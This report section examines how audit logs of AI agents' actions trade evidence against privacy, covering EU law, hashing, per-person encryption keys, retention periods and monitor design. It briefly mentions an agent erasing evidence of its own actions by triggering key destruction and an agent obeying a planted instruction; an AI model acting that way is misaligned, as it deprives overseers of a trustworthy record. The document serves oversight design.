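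Better records also create a risk that people will conclude too much from them. A log can be complete and accurate even when it records a theft, and a verdict of "supported" covers only the policy that the claim names. For example, the evidence can support the claim that every email with an attachment in March had prior approval, but not the claim that the agent behaved well in March. Every attachment could have had an approved grant even if the person who approved a batch of forty never opened them. Log fields also cannot settle whether the agent followed a rule such as "disclose no identifying information", because that depends on what the documents mean. The auditor's report should therefore repeat the exact claim, name the records and their writers, and list each undecidable case with the record that would have resolved it.

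## What the record reveals about people, and what limiting it costs

A second record of every run gives an auditor better evidence, but it also stores more about the people whose requests, mail and files pass through the agent. Even for one small task, the full record of the office agent's run includes the worker's request, Maria's address, the notes on the supplier and the time of each step. A company can store less, but the auditor then has less evidence.

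### Whose data the record holds

Users appear in almost every entry in the record. In the sample log in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the entry for one email gives the user's account name, the recipient's address, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time to the second. A few months of such entries show when an employee starts work, whom she writes to and which tasks she gives the agent.

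People outside the company appear in the record because the agent reads what they wrote. If the recorder stores tool results in full, a customer's explanation of why he can't pay this month goes into the record. He probably doesn't know that an agent read his message, and he has no say in how long the company keeps the copy.

The record can also hold things that the user never saw. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's message stream contains tool results and intermediate reasoning, so it may include sensitive data that the agent never shows anyone. If someone has misfiled a colleague's sick note in the folder "Supplier review", a full log copies the note. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied also need passwords and access keys for their users' accounts. A log that stores the arguments of every call may capture some of these, which makes the log worth stealing.

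*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for collecting more information about agents, but it also raised the privacy concern early. It argues that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents amounts to information about the person. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because their traffic passes through the few companies that run them. A government or one of those companies could abuse that access.

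### How linking sessions builds a profile

To enforce a sequence rule across sessions, the supervisor has to identify which actions belong together. Linking sessions by user makes this possible, but it also connects everything else that user did.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the notice period in her contract on Monday, tidy up her CV on Wednesday, and clear a morning in her calendar on Friday. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest she is looking for another job.

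Adding up weak signals works as well for inferring private facts about people as for catching bad runs. An employer could score employees' requests to the agent for hints of illness, pregnancy or union activity and keep a running total for each person. If the scores were correlated, the employer would often draw false conclusions about people who fit the pattern by chance.

The supervisor can sometimes link actions by the object involved instead of by the person. For example, when an agent copies confidential figures into a new file, the supervisor could flag that file as containing material from a confidential source. If the agent later emailed the file, the supervisor would catch it without storing anything about the employee's other requests. This works when the harm can be traced to a particular file or account, but a user who takes one harmless-looking item from each of fifty files would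 leave no flag that stands out.

### What EU law requires and what it limits

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and under Article 26(6), the organisation that uses the system has the same duty.

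According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the Article 12 duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that only summarises notes about suppliers probably is not.

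Technical standards are meant to supply the details. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft meant to support the AI Act, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In September 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* still described guidance on logging as work in progress. It also found that the standards documents its researchers could read specify what a system should record but not which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore follow such a document and still be unable to show that someone approved every external email.

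The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what a log may contain. Article 5 allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. This right does not apply to data that the organisation must keep under another law, or that it needs for legal claims, free expression, public health, or archiving or research in the public interest.

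The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, does not apply where a company has a legal duty to keep the data. The most natural reading is that a company may refuse to erase an entry while the AI Act requires the company to keep it. But Article 12 of the AI Act only requires recording events that serve certain purposes, so it hardly justifies storing the full text of every email. After six months, the company needs another reason to keep the entry.

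PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) mentions EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering that require some firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. Better guidance may come for other cases. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said it was ready to work with the EU's AI Office on guidelines about how the AI Act and EU data protection law fit together.

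### Erasure from a record that nobody can edit

An append-only record makes erasure hard by design. The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, where erasure is even harder because many parties hold copies. The EDPB published its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* as a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Very little changed between the two, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

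Part of the guidance does not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, though according to the draft the protective measures could be useful there too. The board accepts that deleting one entry from a blockchain may be impractical, but organisations must still comply with the GDPR. It advises them to keep personal data off the chain and put only a cryptographic proof on it. An organisation may retain personal data for the lifetime of the chain only if it can show that the purpose requires it. PPC Land reports that in the final version, the board recommends putting no personal data on the chain if no technical solution can guarantee the right retention period.

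Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder follows part of this advice, since it publishes only fingerprints. But the board treats a fingerprint of personal data as personal data too, even when the organisation has added a secret to it. A company that publishes fingerprints should therefore plan from the start how to make them meaningless later.

### When coded names still count as personal data

A company can replace names with codes before it gives a log to an outside auditor. The EU's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments, then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor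 found that the agency should have told the commenters about this.

According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court ruled that personal opinions relate to the people who hold them, and that coded data is not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. The duty to inform people still applies when the organisation collects the data.

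A coded log of an agent's actions remains personal data for the company that holds the list matching codes to people, but it may not be personal data for an auditor who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. An auditor who reads whole emails can usually identify people, because they sign their emails. If the company expects to send coded logs to an auditor, it should say so when it collects the data.

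It is still unclear when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. Slaughter and May criticise the final blockchain guidelines for not explaining this after the ruling. On the day the board adopted those guidelines, it also approved draft guidelines on anonymisation, which are open for comment until 30 October 2026. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius, two lawyers who summarised the draft, list its three criteria as no record isolation, no linkage and no inference.

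A record used to enforce sequence rules is unlikely to meet the linkage criterion, because the supervisor has to link the reading and the sending to the same user or session. A company should probably assume that any log detailed enough to enforce such rules contains personal data, at least while the company itself holds the log.

### Recording fewer fields

The most reliable way to protect data is not to store it. To enforce the office rule, the recorder could store "confidential file read" instead of the file's name, and "sent to an outsider" instead of the recipient's address. The order of these labels is enough to show whether the agent broke the rule.

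An auditor who sees only labels has to trust whoever assigned them. If someone had marked the confidential note as public, the auditor could discover the mistake from the file's name but not from the label alone. Leaving out fields also rules out other checks. Without recipients, nobody can enforce a daily limit for each payee. In the March email claim, if the recipient were left out, nobody could tell whether any of the emails complied, because the policy requires the approval to name the recipient.

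The designer therefore has to choose the rules before the fields, and a new rule won't work on old entries that lack a field it needs. If the company introduces a limit per payee in June, but the record has identified payees only as "outsider" since January, the company can't tell which payees exceeded the limit in the spring.

### Fingerprints of values that someone can guess

Hashing a field does not hide its value from someone who can guess it. Reversing SHA-256 is infeasible, but anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. A modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second, so it can try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers within seconds. Trying the email addresses of a company's 5,000 employees takes no noticeable time.

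For this reason, the EDPB considers a plain hash generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. It recommends mixing in either a secret key or a long random value, known as a salt, and storing that secret elsewhere. The choice between them affects what an auditor can check:

| What the recorder stores for each payee | Can an outsider find the payee by guessing? | Can an auditor see that two payments went to the same payee? |
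|---|---|---|
| A plain hash | Yes | Yes |
| A hash with one secret key for the whole record | Not without the key | Yes |
| A hash with a new salt for each entry | Not without the salt | Only with the salts and a name to test |

If the record replaces each payee's name with a code made using the same secret key, a payee has the same code throughout, which is enough to check many sequence rules. An auditor can check that a payee appeared in an earlier list of transactions, or add up the payments to each payee, without learning who any of them are. But payment patterns can still reveal private information. For example, a payment of the same amount on the first of every month is probably rent, even if the payee's name is a string of random characters.

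The auditor also can no longer notice near matches. A reader may suspect fraud when a payment goes to an address that is one letter different from the correct one, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The fingerprints of the two addresses don't resemble each other, so in a hashed record this looks like an ordinary payment to a new payee.

To prove to an auditor that an entry belongs to a Merkle tree, the recorder hands over fingerprints that may include a neighbouring entry's. The auditor can then test guesses about the neighbouring entry's text against its fingerprint. A random salt in every entry prevents this. Once the company destroys an entry's salt and text, the remaining fingerprint should be useless for identifying anyone, as long as nobody kept a copy of either.

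### One key for each person

Encryption allows the company to keep the full text for now and remove it later. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, of which 40 record what an employee named Dana did with her agent. The recorder encrypts those 40 with a key that belongs to Dana, and the other 960 with other people's keys. It computes the hash chain over the encrypted text. If *c*(*i*) is the encrypted form of entry *i*, then

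h(i) = H(h(i−1), H(*c*(*i*))).

Dana leaves the company, and after the retention period the company destroys her key. The encrypted text has not changed, so a verifier who recomputes the chain gets the same fingerprints as before, and the last one still matches the checkpoint. If the recorder had computed the chain over the readable text, the verifier could not have read the first of Dana's entries to recompute its fingerprint.

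| What an auditor wants to know | After the company destroys Dana's key |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed or removed one of the 1,000 entries? | The auditor can still check this |
| When did Dana's agent act, and how large was each entry? | Still visible, if the times are outside the encrypted part |
| Did Dana's agent email an outsider after reading a confidential file? | Nobody can tell any more |
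| Did the whole team stay within 5,000 on 3 March? | Unknown, if Dana's entries may include a transfer that day |

The times and sizes of entries can still reveal what people did. Forty entries between midnight and three show when Dana worked, and an entry of 18,204 bytes may match a document of that length. The recorder can hide the sizes by padding entries to a few standard lengths, though this takes more storage. If it also encrypts the times, the entries stay in order, but nobody can check a rule with a deadline once the key is gone.

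Erasure also affects other people's entries. Suppose the supervisor's stored total for 3 March is 4,500, but the transfers that are still readable add up to 3,600. The missing 900 could be a transfer by Dana's agent, or someone could have tampered with the total, and the entries that would show which can no longer be read.

The company can reduce this loss by running the checks before it destroys the key. The supervisor recomputes every total that involves Dana's entries and adds the results to the log, with the version of each rule it applied. An outside auditor could do the same and sign the result. Later readers have to trust that check because they can't repeat it, and they can't use the entries to answer questions that come up after the key is destroyed.

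Destroying a key also erases part of the supervisor's memory. An agent that can trigger this could remove the evidence of what it did without touching the log, so the keys, like the log, have to be outside the agent's reach. People can misuse erasure too. If Dana had used her agent to steal customer data, she could request erasure to hide the theft. The company should record who requested each deletion and who carried it out, and suspend deletion for entries that are part of an investigation. The GDPR's exception for legal claims will often allow the suspension.

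Many entries concern more than one person. An email from Dana to a customer contains data about Dana and the customer, but if only Dana's key protects it, the company can't erase the customer's data separately. The recorder could encrypt the customer's name and address under the customer's own key. For free text, it could require both keys to read the entry, so that destroying either key erases the text for everyone. Erasing the text at a customer's request would then also remove evidence about Dana's agent.

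The method fails if a copy of the key or the text survives in a backup, a monitor's summary or the mail server. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will become outdated if the organisation keeps the data indefinitely, and it treats encrypted personal data as personal data. With the formula above, the company can later delete the encrypted text too and keep only its fingerprint H(*c*(*i*)), which is all the chain needs. The draft blockchain guidelines describe the same kind of remnant, an entry that has lost all its meaning but still lets people verify the others.

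### What a 30-day record misses

A simpler policy is to delete everything after a fixed period. Suppose a company allows its agent to send at most 2,000 customer records to outsiders in any 90 days, and the agent sends 40 a day. It exceeds the limit on day 51 and reaches 3,600 by day 90. A log that keeps entries for 30 days never contains more than 1,200 of these transfers, so an auditor who reads it will not see that the agent exceeded the limit.

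The supervisor can solve this by keeping daily totals after it deletes the entries. Ninety totals, each no more than 2,000, together take about 124 bytes and contain no names. They are enough to enforce the limit, and they reveal very little about the customers, unlike the full entries.

However, totals are only useful for questions that someone thought of beforehand. If the company hears in April that all the records sent in January belonged to patients of one clinic, it can't confirm this from the totals. Deleting the log early was meant to protect those patients, but here it harms them, because an investigator can't identify and notify them.

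Short retention also weakens detection where no rule exists. In an invented example, a monitor gives each day's activity a suspicion score. The scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for normal agents and 0.2 for an agent that is slowly misbehaving. If the monitor adds up the scores and falsely flags 5% of normal agents, it catches 29% of the misbehaving ones after 30 days and 60% after 90. The monitor needs to store only the running total, so the text that was scored could already be deleted by day 90.

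But keeping a suspicion score after its evidence has been deleted is unfair to the employee. If her score crosses the threshold in March because of requests from January that have since been deleted, neither she nor her manager can look up what she asked for. The score is still personal data, and arguably more damaging than the requests. A company that keeps such scores should use them only to decide where to look more closely from then on, and should let them expire too.

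### Who may read the record

A company that must keep the text can limit who reads it. Chan and colleagues distinguish access by detail (statistics, entries without names, or entries with names) and by quantity (the whole log, only the results of approved searches, or only entries requested for a stated reason). They suggest that access to identifiable records could require a compelling need, approval by an independent third party, or both.

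An auditor who can only search for known cases will miss any others. In the March example, searching for the three emails listed in the agent's log would not have turned up the fourth. Restricted access should therefore at least allow a program to compare complete lists and report the differences. A person can then request the few entries that need explaining.

Each time someone reads the record, the system should also log who read it, why, and what they searched for. This lets a privacy officer notice a manager who keeps looking up the same employee. These entries add more personal data, this time about the reviewers, and they help only if someone checks them.

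Access rules don't reduce how much data is stored. A thief who breaks into the store gets everything in readable form unless the company has also encrypted it, and a court can order the company to hand records over or stop deleting them. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. Until that general duty ended in September 2025, OpenAI could not keep its usual promise to users about deletion.

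### Customers with a promise of no retention

Companies that send confidential work to a model provider often want the provider to store nothing. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that some providers let approved customers use a model without logging, on condition that a program checked the traffic for abuse as it passed. Google's version of "no logging" still kept logs for 72 hours. Some customers could also turn off the safety filters.

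By 2025, OpenAI's standard terms let it keep API customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could have their content excluded. Anthropic kept text for up to two years if its systems had flagged it as violating the usage policy, and kept safety classifier scores for up to seven. It could keep classifier results even under its zero-retention agreements. Both companies revise these terms often, so current contracts may differ.

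Keeping the score but deleting the text is the same compromise as keeping totals, and it has the same drawback. If the provider suspends a customer's account because of a score from last year, the customer can't easily dispute that score without the text.

Chan and colleagues emphasise that real-time monitoring doesn't require stored logs, and compare it to a messaging service that deletes harmful messages without keeping a history. This is true if the monitor checks each message on its own. A monitor that applies rules to sequences needs some state, though it can discard it when the session ends. It would then miss anything spread over several sessions, and the provider would have to keep scores or groupings to run a shared memory across conversations.

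If the model provider keeps no copies, an auditor also loses a separate record to check against. Dai and colleagues could check their ledger against the provider's copies only because the provider had kept them. A customer who insists on no retention should therefore run its own second writer, preferably with a checkpoint held by an outsider. The data then stays inside the company, and the outsider receives only fingerprints.

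### How much a company should log

The best argument for wide logging is that nobody can predict which details will matter. Before July 2026, no designer would have thought to record messages left in a store of software packages. METR's investigators could reconstruct how agents used that store because OpenAI had kept long transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Chan and colleagues add that some effects of agents appear only after a long time, possibly after the agent has stopped running, so the logs may have to be kept long after it stops.

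A full record can also protect the people in it. If a confidential file reaches a competitor from an account that Dana shares with her agent, a detailed log may show that the agent sent it after reading a planted instruction. If the record held only a total or a label, Dana would struggle to prove that she didn't send it.

A broad log collects mostly innocent activity, because violations are rare. Employees who know that their employer stores every request may stop asking the agent about a health problem or a conflict with a manager. Some will use a private account with another agent instead, leaving the company with no record of that work. A leak would also do more harm with each month of text the log accumulates, even as older entries become less likely to be needed.

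More text also doesn't necessarily mean better monitoring. In the experiments by Azarafrooz and by Yang and colleagues, models often judged better from a short selection than from the full history. This weakens the case for showing a monitor everything, but it doesn't show that the company could have deleted the rest, because in both studies a program had access to the full history before it made the selection. An investigator may also need the part it left out.

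These arguments apply to different kinds of data, so a company doesn't have to choose a single retention period. The fields that sequence rules depend on take little space and reveal less than full text, so they are the best candidates for longer storage. The text of emails and files is more sensitive and becomes much less useful once reviewers have dealt with any alarms. For an agent that reads mail and sends summaries, it seems defensible to start by keeping the fields for six months and the encrypted text for 30 days, with longer storage for runs under investigation. An agent that moves money or decides on job applications needs more. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend matching data collection to the risk of what the agent does.

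The company that sets these limits might itself want to watch its staff or hide its own mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. In a workplace, an elected staff representative could hold one of two keys needed to open identifiable records. That would stop a manager from browsing them alone, but it would also slow an urgent investigation. The monitor should therefore be able to pause the agent without either key.
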